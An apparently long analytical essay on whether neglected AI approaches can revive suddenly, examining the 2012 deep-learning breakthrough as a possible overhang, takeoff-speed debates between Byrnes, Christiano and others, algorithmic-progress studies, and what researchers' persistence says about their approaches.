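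Speech recognition improved about as much as image recognition, and a year earlier. Seide, Li and Yu cut the share of words that a system got wrong in recorded phone calls from 27.4 to 18.5 percent (*Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, 2011). That is a third fewer errors, while AlexNet made 37 percent fewer than its closest rival. In a 2013 talk, *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Seide called the gain arguably the largest that any single technology had brought to the field. The system combined a neural network with hidden Markov models, which neural networks later helped to replace. Neither source gives the trend before 2011, so the gain can't be converted into years of progress at the earlier rate.

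These results look like a run of successes from 2009 to 2012, of which AlexNet was the most visible. Its success probably seems more sudden than it was because the contest's entrants switched to neural networks so quickly afterwards. Their switch reflects adoption, which can be fast without any overhang. Krizhevsky and colleagues had published their code, and it ran on graphics cards sold for gaming. Adoption can also lag behind the scores, as it did after the handwriting results of 2009 and 2010.

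### Whether the inputs had been idle

For most of the delay, the computing power and data that neural networks needed were missing, not idle. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that until shortly before AlexNet, collections of labelled images held tens of thousands of pictures, whereas AlexNet trained on 1.2 million.

Records of computing power support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates how many operations it took to train well-known learning systems. From 1959 to 2012 the number doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about that often. AI's periods of low funding and interest had little effect on this rate. If researchers had left more and more computing power unused during those periods, the computation used in training should have fallen behind the chips and then jumped.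 *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in a larger set of systems. Training computation doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards, with no noticeable discontinuity between the two periods.

This evidence has gaps. Sevilla and colleagues had only 19 systems from before 2010, and OpenAI aimed for accuracy only within a factor of ten in its older estimates. Both lists include only notable systems, so they leave out experiments that nobody thought worth running. And if researchers had always used a tenth of the computing power they could afford, their use would still have followed Moore's law.

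Graphics chips are the exception. Before 2007, people who wanted to use one for other work had to write the calculation as a set of drawing operations. Then Nvidia released CUDA, which let people program its chips in an ordinary way. A few groups had already run small neural networks on graphics chips, but OpenAI describes their use in machine learning as uncommon before 2012. At the rate training computation grew before 2010, as estimated by Sevilla and colleagues, a 40-fold gain in speed would have taken about nine years. AlexNet took some 470 quadrillion operations to train, over 2,000 times the level at the end of that trend. An increase of that size would have taken about 20 years at the old rate. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet in under a week with two gaming cards. Part of the gap had already closed by then, since the 2010 digit network needed more than a quadrillion weight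 updates, at least five times the level of the old trend.

The data also went unused at first. ImageNet came out in 2009 and attracted little attention for its first couple of years, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. So some inputs did sit idle, but for about three to five years rather than decades.

### Whether the old method could absorb them

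The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy writes in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning* that AlexNet's design and training algorithm would have been "extremely recognizable" to Yann LeCun in 1989. The 2010 digit record supports this claim, because it required no new algorithm.

AlexNet did need some changes. Its units used the function

θ(x) = max(0, x)

which passes positive inputs through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The smooth curves that earlier networks used are nearly flat for large inputs, so learning slows down there. In a test on small photographs, a four-layer network with the new units reached the same training error six times faster than one with the old units. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that they could not have experimented with networks as large as AlexNet otherwise. They also needed ways to stop the network from memorising its training images, such as showing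 it shifted and mirrored copies. These were fairly small repairs, but someone who gave a 1989 network the same chips and photographs would probably have been disappointed at first.

Growth after 2012 fits an overhang less well. Catch-up growth should slow once the method has used up the accumulated stock, but training computation kept doubling about every six months until at least 2022. At that rate it grows about 1,500-fold in five years, compared with sevenfold at the old pace. OpenAI attributes the faster growth mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Companies took more than a decade to spend money they could have spent on chips sooner, so even if that money counts as an overhang, it produced a long period of faster growth rather than a jump.

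### Heninger's search for other examples

A single case with a two-year trend is weak evidence for overhangs, so it would help to know how often other technologies have had them. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs for steady growth, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. The graphs came from the 135 entries of the Performance Curve Database, which mostly record the cost and output of technologies over time, and from 21 AI Impacts case studies on discontinuities. A case counted as an overhang only if the pause had an outside cause, such as a war or a ban, and the catch-up came from better inputs.

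Heninger summarizes the result as "No." The closest case was the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939, when the Second World War moved industry to other work. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, but the record did not rise significantly until a jet-powered car first broke it in 1963. It then rose very quickly for two years and stalled again, not quite reaching the old trend. Few people had spent much money on the record, and Heninger suspects that somebody would have built a jet car earlier if the record had mattered more.

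Two other technologies had curves that looked more like an overhang, but Heninger excluded them because their pauses came from technical limits:

- **Optical cables.** Their capacity grew through a series of designs, each of which improved quickly and then levelled off. Most new designs needed one major change. The fourth needed three at the same time, so it arrived late and then caught up with the old trend.
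- **Particle accelerators.** The energy they reached grew slowly as each design approached its limits, then quickly when physicists found a new one.

Heninger was addressing the worry that if governments paused AI development for several years, chips would keep improving and AI would leap forward when the pause ended. Only an interruption from outside is a precedent for such a pause. He accepts that AI could stall for technical reasons and then grow rapidly under a new paradigm, but calls this a different concern. He also gives reasons to expect little catch-up after a ban. Governments seldom lift bans completely, investors and students move to other fields in the meantime, and inputs such as chips may improve more slowly without one of their main customers.

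His search supports a weaker conclusion than the one in his summary. He doesn't say how many of the pauses he saw had outside causes, so the land speed record is one partial overhang among an unknown number of such pauses. If there were only three or four, one partial overhang wouldn't be rare.

The search would also miss most neglected approaches. A graph of the best results in a field shows a pause only if every method stalls, so it won't reveal that one method lies idle while others keep improving. In image recognition, for example, other methods lowered the error rate from 2010 to 2011 without any deep networks in the contest.

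### Which kind of pause neural networks had

Some causes of the delay were external. Researchers and funders had moved to symbolic AI in the 1960s, and prejudice against neural networks lasted until the delay ended. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that around the time of AlexNet, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks.

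Even if all this hostility had vanished in 1995, researchers would still have had ordinary processors that suited neural networks badly, no programmable graphics chips for another 12 years, and no collection of a million labelled photographs. More interest might have brought the photographs sooner, since ImageNet depended on the web and on people paid to label pictures. More people might also have bought the neural network chips that failed in the 1990s. But much of the delay would probably have remained. It therefore mostly resembles the delay in optical cables, where several changes had to come together. Heninger set aside delays of this class, so his negative result is not evidence against a jump of this kind.

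The land speed record still resembles the last few years before AlexNet, because in both cases another industry had paid for the input, which took about five years to have an effect. Private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after 1958, so for most of the pause the car builders weren't ignoring a better engine either. If neural networks had an overhang, it dates from the release of CUDA in 2007 rather than the decline of the 1960s. A few years of unused inputs would also roughly match a jump of three to six years, but the trend is so short that this could easily be a coincidence.

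## Whether the next neglected approach would arrive suddenly

For most of their long delay, neural networks lacked the chips and data they needed. A neglected approach that began to work today would already have both available, provided it could use them. People who forecast AI disagree about whether it would then overtake the field within months or over several years.

### Byrnes's case for a sudden arrival

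In 2025, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued that the next approach would arrive very fast. He doesn't expect language models to become able to found and run a large company without human help. He thinks a different approach will be able to, probably one that works like the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

Byrnes's main evidence is that the brain already does it. The human cortex has about 100 million similar units, and he believes they all run roughly the same learning algorithm, starting from random settings. The design must be fairly simple, because it fits in a genome of about 25,000 genes that also describes the rest of the body. People with this one design invented farming, science and computers. Nobody knows how the algorithm works, and researchers have built only toy simulations from their theories.

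Byrnes guesses that once somebody works out the approach, training a system to human level will take a thousandth of the computation used for the language models of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the new system would need about 2 × 10²², which he thinks something like a single gaming graphics card could supply. He also guesses that after the first clearly impressive results, making the system far better than humans in nearly every field would take researchers between zero and two years, and at most 30 person-years of work.

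Until shortly before it arrived, the approach would look like probabilistic programming (writing statistical models as computer programs) does now, with a few benchmark wins, some niche uses and a small group of enthusiasts. Byrnes thinks it will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years. He cites the neural network revival to argue that this timeline isn't too short, since deep learning was still a backwater in 2012.

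Byrnes expects so little work to remain at the end because of how such a system would learn. A language model imitates human text, so it becomes useful early and improves in visible steps. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, and he thinks most of the difficulty comes before it can do anything that language models can't. He compares such a system to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to skilled human level took a lot of work, but making it far better than any human took little more.

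One critic replied that this second stage would still take 30 to 300 times as much computation. How long that would take to supply depends on how much the first version used. If it ran on one graphics card, a company could supply 300 cards almost at once. If it already filled the largest data centre, and the available computation doubled every six months, the wait would be two and a half to four years. The speed of Byrnes's scenario therefore depends heavily on his low estimate of the computation required. He bases that estimate on opinions about what the brain computes, since there is no working system to measure.

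### Why nobody would have found it already

One objection is that companies spend billions of dollars on AI, so somebody should already have found a much better approach if one existed. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when people could have built them many years earlier, but he gives four examples where he thinks this happened: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He adds that a million-dollar prize had not led to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, even though the proof might turn out to be short.

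Byrnes picked these examples because they succeeded, so they show only that such breakthroughs are possible. Chain reactions are a doubtful case because, as Byrnes acknowledges, physicists lacked the theory until shortly before the breakthrough. He replies that AI may also be missing a piece of theory. In the other three cases, probably very few people were looking for the improvement, and suitcase design didn't attract the billions of dollars a year that AI does. These three are therefore better precedents for a neglected approach than for AI as a whole.

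### Christiano's case for gradual progress

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is a leading defender of the gradual view. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes Christiano's debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden leap. Christiano predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. AI would push growth to about 19 percent a year before pushing it to 100 percent, so the world would have some warning. But he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

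He argues that weaker versions of a technology usually come before strong ones. Many people also compete to improve a valuable technology, and they use up the easy gains. By the time someone builds a very powerful version, slightly less powerful ones should already be in use.

Byrnes's critic applied this argument to brain-like AI. The critic expected early versions to be inefficient, so people would run them on large clusters and probably combine them with language models. That would happen more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman system on a gaming card. Another commenter argued that partial copies of the brain should be useful too, because evolution built the brain through small changes that each had to be useful.

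A third commenter saw a gap in that reasoning. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines that worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Researchers who copy the brain won't necessarily find its parts in the order they evolved, so their early versions could be useless even though the simpler brains that preceded it worked.

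### Whether neglect weakens the argument

The argument for gradual progress assumes that many people are looking for improvements. Humans are vastly better at technology than chimpanzees, although the two species are closely related, which looks like a counterexample. Christiano's explanation is that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technological ability, so large improvements were still available. In a later online discussion, one participant explained the printing press similarly. Copying about 50,000 manuscripts a year took some 25,000 person-years of labour, but far less effort went into finding better ways to copy them.

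A neglected approach also has few people using up its easy gains, so it could improve suddenly. But most people would notice only changes in the best result achieved by any method, and the leading methods are not neglected. Suppose the leading method scores 100 on a test and a neglected one scores 20. If the neglected method rises to 90 in a year, the best score stays at 100. If it reaches 110 the year after, the best score rises by only 10 percent.

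The world would see a big jump only if the neglected method went from 20 to something like 300 before anyone had time to react. Neglect makes this more likely, but the method must also be improving extremely fast when it overtakes the leader. Byrnes's estimate of at most 30 person-years implies this speed, which is the part of his argument with the least evidence.

### A count of jumps in 50 technologies

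Participants in the same discussion kept mentioning a 5 percent chance of a large discontinuity. The forecaster Nuño Sempere replied that this was much too low for technologies in general, and posted the data from his earlier *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He had taken 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories, read about each one and judged whether its progress had ever jumped. He thought 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He judged the jump to be big in 12 of the 50 technologies (24 percent), including aviation, printing, aluminium and radar.

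The list's editors probably weren't thinking about discontinuities, so the count isn't limited to successes. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports ten clear and abrupt jumps from AI Impacts' study of 37 trends. But AI Impacts mostly studied cases that someone already suspected were discontinuous, so its results don't show how common jumps are.

Sempere's measurements are weak. He relied mainly on Wikipedia and his own judgement, and warned that his interest in discontinuities might lead him to see too many. AI Impacts had measured eight of his technologies and found jumps in only three. Sempere assumed that about a third of his 12 big jumps would pass a stricter test, which leaves four in 50 technologies, or 8 percent. He also explained the printing press as an overhang from Chinese printing, but marked that explanation as probably wrong after another commenter objected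 that Gutenberg developed his method independently.

These percentages cover the whole history of a technology, whereas a forecaster wants to know about a particular period. Counting from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later, the first big jump took 88 years on average. Sempere turned this into a rate of about 1 percent a year for technologies that have a jump at all. Then

chance within n years = chance of ever having a jump × (1 − (1 − yearly rate)ⁿ)

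Over ten years this gives 0.8 percent if 8 percent of technologies ever have a jump, and 2.3 percent if 24 percent do. For AI, Sempere raised the chance of ever having a jump to 30 percent and the annual rate to 2 percent, which gives 5.5 percent per decade, but he said he had no principled basis for the change. All of these figures include jumps from approaches that nobody had neglected, so the chance of a jump from a neglected one must be lower.

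### Gains that appear only at large scale

According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms cut the computation a language model needed to reach a given performance 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which changes were responsible. They removed improvements from a small transformer, separately and together, and measured how much more computation it needed. They also trained transformers and LSTMs, the leading recurrent networks before the transformer, of various sizes.

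Small-scale experiments could account for less than a 100-fold gain, even after adding other researchers' estimates for changes the experiments hadn't tested. Most individual changes gave less than a twofold gain, and these gains stayed about the same at every scale. The gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers, however, grew with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. With the computation typical of 2017, the gap was about 77-fold.

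Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for 2023. At that size, even an early transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. Developers gained another factor of 3.7 by correcting how they divided computation between larger models and more data, and a factor of 2.6 from changes that help equally at every scale. Multiplied together, these factors give a total gain of about 3,360-fold. With only 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give in a decade.

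The large figures are uncertain because they are extrapolated from experiments on models with at most 29 million weights. Developers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on scaling LSTMs. With better settings, large LSTMs might outperform the extrapolation.

These results matter for any approach that researchers have tested only in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms could perform worse than existing ones at small scale and better at large scale. Sutton's general methods followed this pattern, losing to specialised ones until more computation was available. But a company that already owns a large cluster could take such an approach from a failed small test to a successful large one within weeks, and the success would look sudden to outsiders.

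An approach of this kind needs a lot of computation to outperform others, so the surprise would come from a large company. Byrnes expects nearly the opposite, a thousandfold reduction in computation that someone with a gaming graphics card could exploit. None of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested came close to that at small scale. They studied only existing methods, so their results don't refute Byrnes, but they leave his scenario without a precedent in the recent history of language models.

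Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the 77-fold gain from transformers equals about three years of growth, close to the lower estimates of AlexNet's jump. The most important architectural change in recent AI was therefore a sizeable jump, but far smaller than a leap from obscurity to superhuman ability.

### How much of a new approach AI would need

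Some sceptics accept that AI needs a new paradigm and conclude that human-level AI must be far away. Marcus agrees about the need for a new paradigm, answering "Probably so" in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, his reply to an earlier essay by Alexander. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander argues that this conclusion doesn't follow, because it depends on how much would have to change.

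Alexander pictures AI methods as a family tree and asks where a new method would branch off. The new method would very likely still use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning. Yann LeCun thinks human-level AI could come from deep learning but not from language models, and Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else. The missing discovery might therefore be about as big as the transformer, which dates from 2017, or at most as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010.

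To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's law. In a companion essay, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he recommends it as the default for processes that nobody understands, which on average continue for about as long as they already have. His figures fit the formula

chance of a discovery within t years = t ÷ (t + years since the last one)

Nine years after the transformer, the chance of another discovery of that size is 25 percent within three years and 50 percent within nine. For a discovery as big as deep learning, which came 16 years ago, the chance is 25 percent within about five years and 50 percent within 16.

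Alexander's own list of landmarks shows how rough the formula is. The list has nothing between multi-layer networks in 1967 and deep learning in 2010. In 1976, the formula would have given a 50 percent chance of the next landmark by 1985 and 79 percent by 2010. The wait was long, but not long enough to discredit the formula. A greater weakness is that the formula doesn't show whether one more discovery would be enough.

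The formula gives a 53 percent chance of a transformer-sized discovery within ten years, compared with about 3 percent for the comeback of any single neglected approach. Both estimates can be right, because the next discovery could come from an idea that was never neglected, as the transformer did.

Alexander expects little delay after the discovery. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time building larger models, and the computers for large models now exist. He also thinks companies already have proposals for new paradigms but won't risk pursuing them while language models keep improving. If that improvement stopped, he expects that companies would be confused for a few months while they tried these ideas, and that progress would then resume at the old rate from where language models had left off. Alexander therefore agrees with Byrnes that a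 new approach could come soon, but he doesn't expect it to bring a leap.

The best reply is that scaling up takes knowledge as well as chips. Developers at first trained transformers on too little data for their size, and Gundlach and colleagues write that finding the best way to scale them took many years. A new approach would probably need some of the same work. It might also run badly on existing chips, as capsule networks did, which would make much of today's computing capacity useless for it.

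Readers of Alexander's essay raised another difficulty. Byrnes has argued that a system trained by imitation can't be turned into one that keeps learning throughout its life. If so, companies couldn't simply add this ability to their existing models. Others replied that language models now also learn by reinforcement, and that companies may have little commercial reason to pursue continual learning while they replace their models every few months. Neither side had an experiment that would settle the question.

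### Cheap computation and research agents

A reader of Byrnes's essay argued that if language models fell short, there would be no reason to expect a much better approach within ten years, because neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its algorithm. Byrnes's critic answered that computation had only recently become cheap enough for the necessary experiments. In 2025 he estimated that 3 × 10²³ operations, perhaps as many as a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000, and he expected the price to fall to $30,000 in five years.

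At the 2025 price, a dollar buys about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. The table shows what training runs of different sizes would cost at that price, excluding the cost of failed runs and staff.

| Training run | Operations | Cost of computation |
|---|---|---|
| Very small test | 10¹⁶ | under 1 cent |
| Test large enough to show a 20- to 50-fold gain from transformers | 10¹⁹ | $7 |
| Typical budget for a notable model in 2023 | 1.3 × 10²² | $9,000 |
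| Byrnes's guess for human-level AI | 2 × 10²² | $13,000 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | $13 million |

Testing 1,000 old ideas with 10¹⁹ operations each would therefore take only about $7,000 of computation. The larger constraint would be the time people need to write the code and find good settings, which AI research agents could reduce. Alexander expects AI research to speed up further once AI systems can contribute. In 2025, Byrnes expected language models to remain helpful tools, like a programming library, and humans to find the next approach.

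Even with tireless agents, someone would have to sort real successes from false alarms. Suppose that two of the 1,000 ideas would work at large scale, and that the small test passes 80 percent of good ideas and 5 percent of bad ones. It would pass one or two good ideas and about 50 bad ones. Rerunning those that passed with a typical 2023 budget would cost about $450,000, which a large company could easily afford. But an idea that looks worse at small scale would fail the first test, so agents would have to run each idea at several sizes and measure how fast it improves.

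A false alarm of this kind occurred in 2025. The hierarchical reasoning model, a small recurrent network with 27 million weights, did surprisingly well on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, after training on about 1,000 examples. One forum writer took this as a sign that a new approach was close. He gave a 75 percent chance that within six months a model from this line of research would match GPT-4's language ability with at most a tenth as many weights. ARC-AGI's organisers then found that an ordinary transformer did about as well in the same set-up, and the writer conceded that his prediction had become less likely.

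Widespread retesting could make revivals less sudden, because many groups would see an approach improving before it overtook the leading method. The easy gains would also go to whoever found them first, as Christiano's argument requires. If one company did the testing in secret, a revival might still surprise outsiders. Agents can easily retest only approaches that run on existing chips, so spiking networks, whose main advantage depends on special hardware, could stay neglected for much longer.

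## What the persistence of a few researchers is evidence of

Few outsiders can test a neglected approach themselves, so many judge it by the people who believe in it. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio kept working on neural networks after most of their field had moved on, and they turned out to be right. Advocates of other approaches often invoke persistence narratives, which are histories that credit the revival to these researchers' refusal to give up.

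### The pioneers' account

In a 2015 review in *Nature*, the three researchers wrote that most machine learning researchers had abandoned neural networks by the late 1990s, and that a group brought together by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research revived interest in deep networks around 2006. All three belonged to that group.

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for breakthroughs that made deep neural networks a critical part of computing. Hinton and the physicist John Hopfield won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for discoveries and inventions that made machine learning with neural networks possible. Both awards were for technical work, and neither citation mentions persistence. But when the Association for Computing Machinery announced the Turing Award, it also described the three winners as part of a small group who had stayed committed to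 neural networks in the early 2000s, when others were sceptical.

The persistence of a few researchers partly explains the neural network revival, but it explains who was ready in 2012 better than why the revival happened then. Somebody had to know how to train deep networks when graphics chips and large collections of images became available, and Hinton's students did. But the chips and images would have arrived anyway, and other groups were already winning contests with deep networks before AlexNet.

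Other people treat the story as advice. In a 2017 interview with Andrew Ng, Hinton told young researchers to trust their intuitions even if everybody else called them nonsense. He argued that people with good intuitions will eventually succeed, and that for people with bad ones it doesn't matter what they do. The first claim ignores timing, since a person can be right several decades too early. The second seems wrong, because someone with poor intuitions can still do useful work by following other people's results.

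People also use the story as evidence that somebody who disagrees with the field today is right. It supports that conclusion only if people with good approaches persist more often than people with bad ones.

### People who persisted with less success

Douglas Lenat worked on Cyc, his collection of common-sense rules, from 1984 until he died in 2023. Jeff Hawkins, known for Palm's handheld computers, published a theory of the cortex in 2004 and co-founded Numenta the next year to turn it into software. The result was hierarchical temporal memory. Hinton belongs on the list a second time for his work on capsule networks.

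| Researcher and approach | Years | Support | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, neural networks | 1972–2012 | University posts, later a Canadian research programme | Dominant method |
| Lenat, Cyc | 1984–2023 | An industry consortium, then his own company; roughly $200 million in all | Niche use, some influence on other systems |
| Hawkins, hierarchical temporal memory | Since 2004 | His own company | Niche use, mainly spotting anomalies in streams of data |
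| Hinton, capsules | 2011–2021 | Google's research laboratory | A few components |

Lenat kept going for about as long as Hinton did before AlexNet, and lack of money wasn't why he failed. Hawkins has persisted for more than two decades and now works on a successor to his theory. Anyone who judged these projects by their leaders' commitment would have expected all of them to succeed.

The likelihood ratio for persistence is

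share of people with good approaches who persist ÷ share of people with bad approaches who persist

We can't measure it from these four cases, since all of them were chosen for persistence. An estimate would also have to include people who quit. Bernard Widrow and the Stanford Research Institute group, for example, left neural networks in the 1960s, and the approach later succeeded. Nobody seems to have counted such people, or the much larger number who must have given up on approaches that deserved to be abandoned.

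Researchers with good approaches are probably a little more likely to persist than those with bad ones, since researchers learn things about their own approach that outsiders don't, and bad news should make some of them stop. If 60 percent of people with good approaches persist, compared with 50 percent of people with bad ones, the ratio is 1.2, and persistence raises the estimated chance that an approach will work from 5 percent to 5.9 percent.

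Very long persistence may even count against an approach, because researchers stop being dissenters once their approach succeeds. If a good approach has a 3 percent chance of breaking through each year, about 60 percent of good approaches will break through within 30 years. If the same share of researchers quit good and bad approaches, an approach that began with a 5 percent chance of being good and still has only its loyal followers after 30 years now has about a 2 percent chance of being good.

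### Whether people who call a surprise correctly forecast well

Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that a correct prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They derived this from a formal model and found it consistent with two laboratory experiments and with professional economists' forecasts. Their result is a reason to doubt an argument that a supporter could make, that Hinton deserves attention and his judgement about the next approach should count for more because he was right when nearly everyone else was wrong.

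Keohane (2011), in *That guy who called the big one?*, describes how Denrell and Fang used forecasts that about 50 economists made in a regular Wall Street Journal survey from July 2002 to July 2005. An outcome counted as extreme if it was at least 20 percent above or below the average prediction. If the average forecast for inflation was 2.5 percent, for example, 3 percent would qualify. Economists who were better at calling extreme outcomes had worse records overall.

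*"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, an interview with Denrell (2013), reports that the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts (six) also had the worst overall record. That analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5 percent on average, compared with 17.4 percent for the others. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, came first in one survey after he raised his inflation forecast because a clothing company couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He had come 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous surveys.

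Suppose, for example, that an extreme event occurs in 50 of 1,000 periods. A careful forecaster rarely predicts one, while a bold forecaster predicts one in 40 percent of periods, chosen at random.

| | Extreme events predicted | Of those, correct | Wrong forecasts of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful forecaster | 10 | 3 | 54 |
| Bold forecaster | 400 | 20 | 410 |

If 80 of 100 forecasters are careful and 20 are bold, the careful ones make 240 correct extreme predictions and the bold ones make 400. Someone who has just made a correct extreme prediction therefore has about a 62 percent chance of being bold, although only 20 percent of forecasters are. Counting the misses makes the two types easy to tell apart, because 30 percent of the careful forecasters' extreme predictions come true, compared with only 5 percent of the bold ones'.

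The problem gets worse if people check forecasts only after something extreme has happened. In the 50 periods with an extreme event, the bold forecaster was right 20 times and the careful one three times. Someone who predicted an extreme event every time would have been right all 50 times. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) makes this point about disasters, where judging forecasters only after a catastrophe makes "always predicting calamity" a worthwhile strategy. Looking back from AlexNet to see who had believed in neural networks has the same flaw, because it would give a perfect score to anyone who believed in every neglected approach.

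Inflation forecasts are an imperfect comparison, however. Three years of data from 50 people isn't much, and the figure of 41.5 percent describes one person. Hinton also helped his own prediction come true by making neural networks work, which an economist forecasting inflation can't do. Denrell distinguishes tasks that depend on a well-defined skill, such as sprinting, from tasks that depend heavily on chance, such as trading shares. AI research must lie between the two. Hinton's success is good evidence that he is an exceptional researcher, so his new ideas probably deserve a more careful reading. It is much weaker evidence that he can tell which neglected approach will win, and his record with capsules fits that view.

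### Why a field can still use stubborn people

A researcher can be useful to a field without being right. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) begins with the chemists of the 1780s, who had to choose between Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry and the older theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. If the evidence had favoured Lavoisier by 51 to 49 and every chemist had followed it, nobody would have been left to work on a theory that was almost as likely to be true. Kitcher calls such a community badly run, even though each member is reasonable.

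Kitcher is therefore grateful to the "stubborn minority". His examples include Joseph Priestley, who defended phlogiston long after nearly everyone else had dropped it, and Alexander du Toit, who defended continental drift when geophysicists thought they had shown it to be impossible. Kitcher thinks both served their fields, although only du Toit was right.

One might avoid the puzzle by separating belief from pursuit, so that a scientist can believe the better-supported theory but work on the other one. Kitcher replies that this is rational only for a scientist who wants the whole community to succeed and can see that others are already working on the leading theory. In his view, a scientist working alone who wants the truth should work on the theory most likely to be true.

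He then works out how a community should divide itself between two methods of solving a problem, assuming that at most one will succeed. In the simpler version, the chance that a method succeeds with n workers is

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where p is its chance with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly extra workers help. Each new worker adds less than the one before. With N workers in all, the best number to put on the better method is

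n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k

The table applies this to 100 workers, with k = 0.05 and a better method that has a 60 percent chance of success with unlimited effort. If all 100 work on that method, they succeed 59.6 percent of the time.

| Chance of the weaker method with unlimited effort | Workers it should get | Chance that the community succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43 | 83.0% |
| 5% | 25 | 62.2% |
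| 1% | 9 | 59.7% |

A method with only a 5 percent chance should get 25 of the 100 workers, because those 25 would add very little to the better method. If the chance is 1 percent, dividing the workers gains almost nothing.

Kitcher also asks whether scientists with "baser motives" might help their community more than high-minded ones. With the numbers above, they sometimes would. Suppose all 100 work on the better method and each has the same chance of making the discovery, about 0.6 percent. One who moved alone to the 30 percent method would have a 1.5 percent chance, so ambition alone would be enough reason to move. Moving to the 5 percent method would cut that person's chance to 0.24 percent, though it would still raise the community's chance slightly. Ambition alone wouldn't lead anyone to be the first to try the 5 percent method, but an exaggerated belief in it might.

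The result changes if a method needs a critical mass of workers before it makes much progress. In Kitcher's model of that case, if a method needs the entire workforce or more to reach its full promise, everyone should work on the better method. A handful of loyal researchers may therefore contribute little to an AI approach that shows its advantages only at large scale, however long they continue.

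### How a field can settle too early

Stubborn people can also protect a field from bad luck in its early experiments. Stomach ulcers are a well-known example. Bacteria had been one of two leading explanations since the 1870s. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but he had used a stain that shows this kind of bacterium poorly. Most researchers dropped the idea for about 20 years. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, apparently successfully, but he couldn't get his results published and the authorities fined him. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall eventually showed that bacteria are the main cause, and won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

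In 2010 the philosopher Kevin Zollman used this history to introduce a model in which a group makes such a mistake even though each member reasons well. Scientists choose between two methods with unknown success rates, like gamblers choosing between two slot machines. Each scientist uses whichever method currently looks better, then updates on their own results and those of colleagues in their network. Scientists get evidence about a method only when someone uses it, so if everyone abandons the better method after a run of bad luck, no one will find out that it was better.

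A simplified version has three researchers, who know that the old method works 50 percent of the time. The new one really works 60 percent of the time. Each starts with a belief equivalent to having already seen a successes and b failures, and updates it by the rule

estimate = (a + new successes) ÷ (a + b + new trials)

| Researcher | Starting belief (a, b) | Starting estimate | After 3 successes in 10 trials | After 60 more in 100 |
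|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3, 2 | 60% | 40% | 57% |
| Ben | 11, 9 | 55% | 47% | 57% |
| Cora | 60, 40 | 60% | 57% | 59% |

The first ten trials go unusually badly. Ann and Ben conclude that the new method is worse than the old one and give it up, which is reasonable given what they know. Without Cora, nobody would test the method further. Because she started with a much firmer belief in it, she carries on for another 100 trials, and the others return to the method after seeing her results.

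If Cora had been wrong and the new method had worked just 40 percent of the time, she would have given up after only about 80 more trials. Someone with ten times as firm a belief (600, 400) would have needed nearly 1,000. Zollman found that a group could keep testing both methods for long enough either by limiting how many results its members see or by giving them extreme starting beliefs. When he combined the two, disagreement never ended and the group failed to settle on the truth, so diversity helped only if it was temporary.

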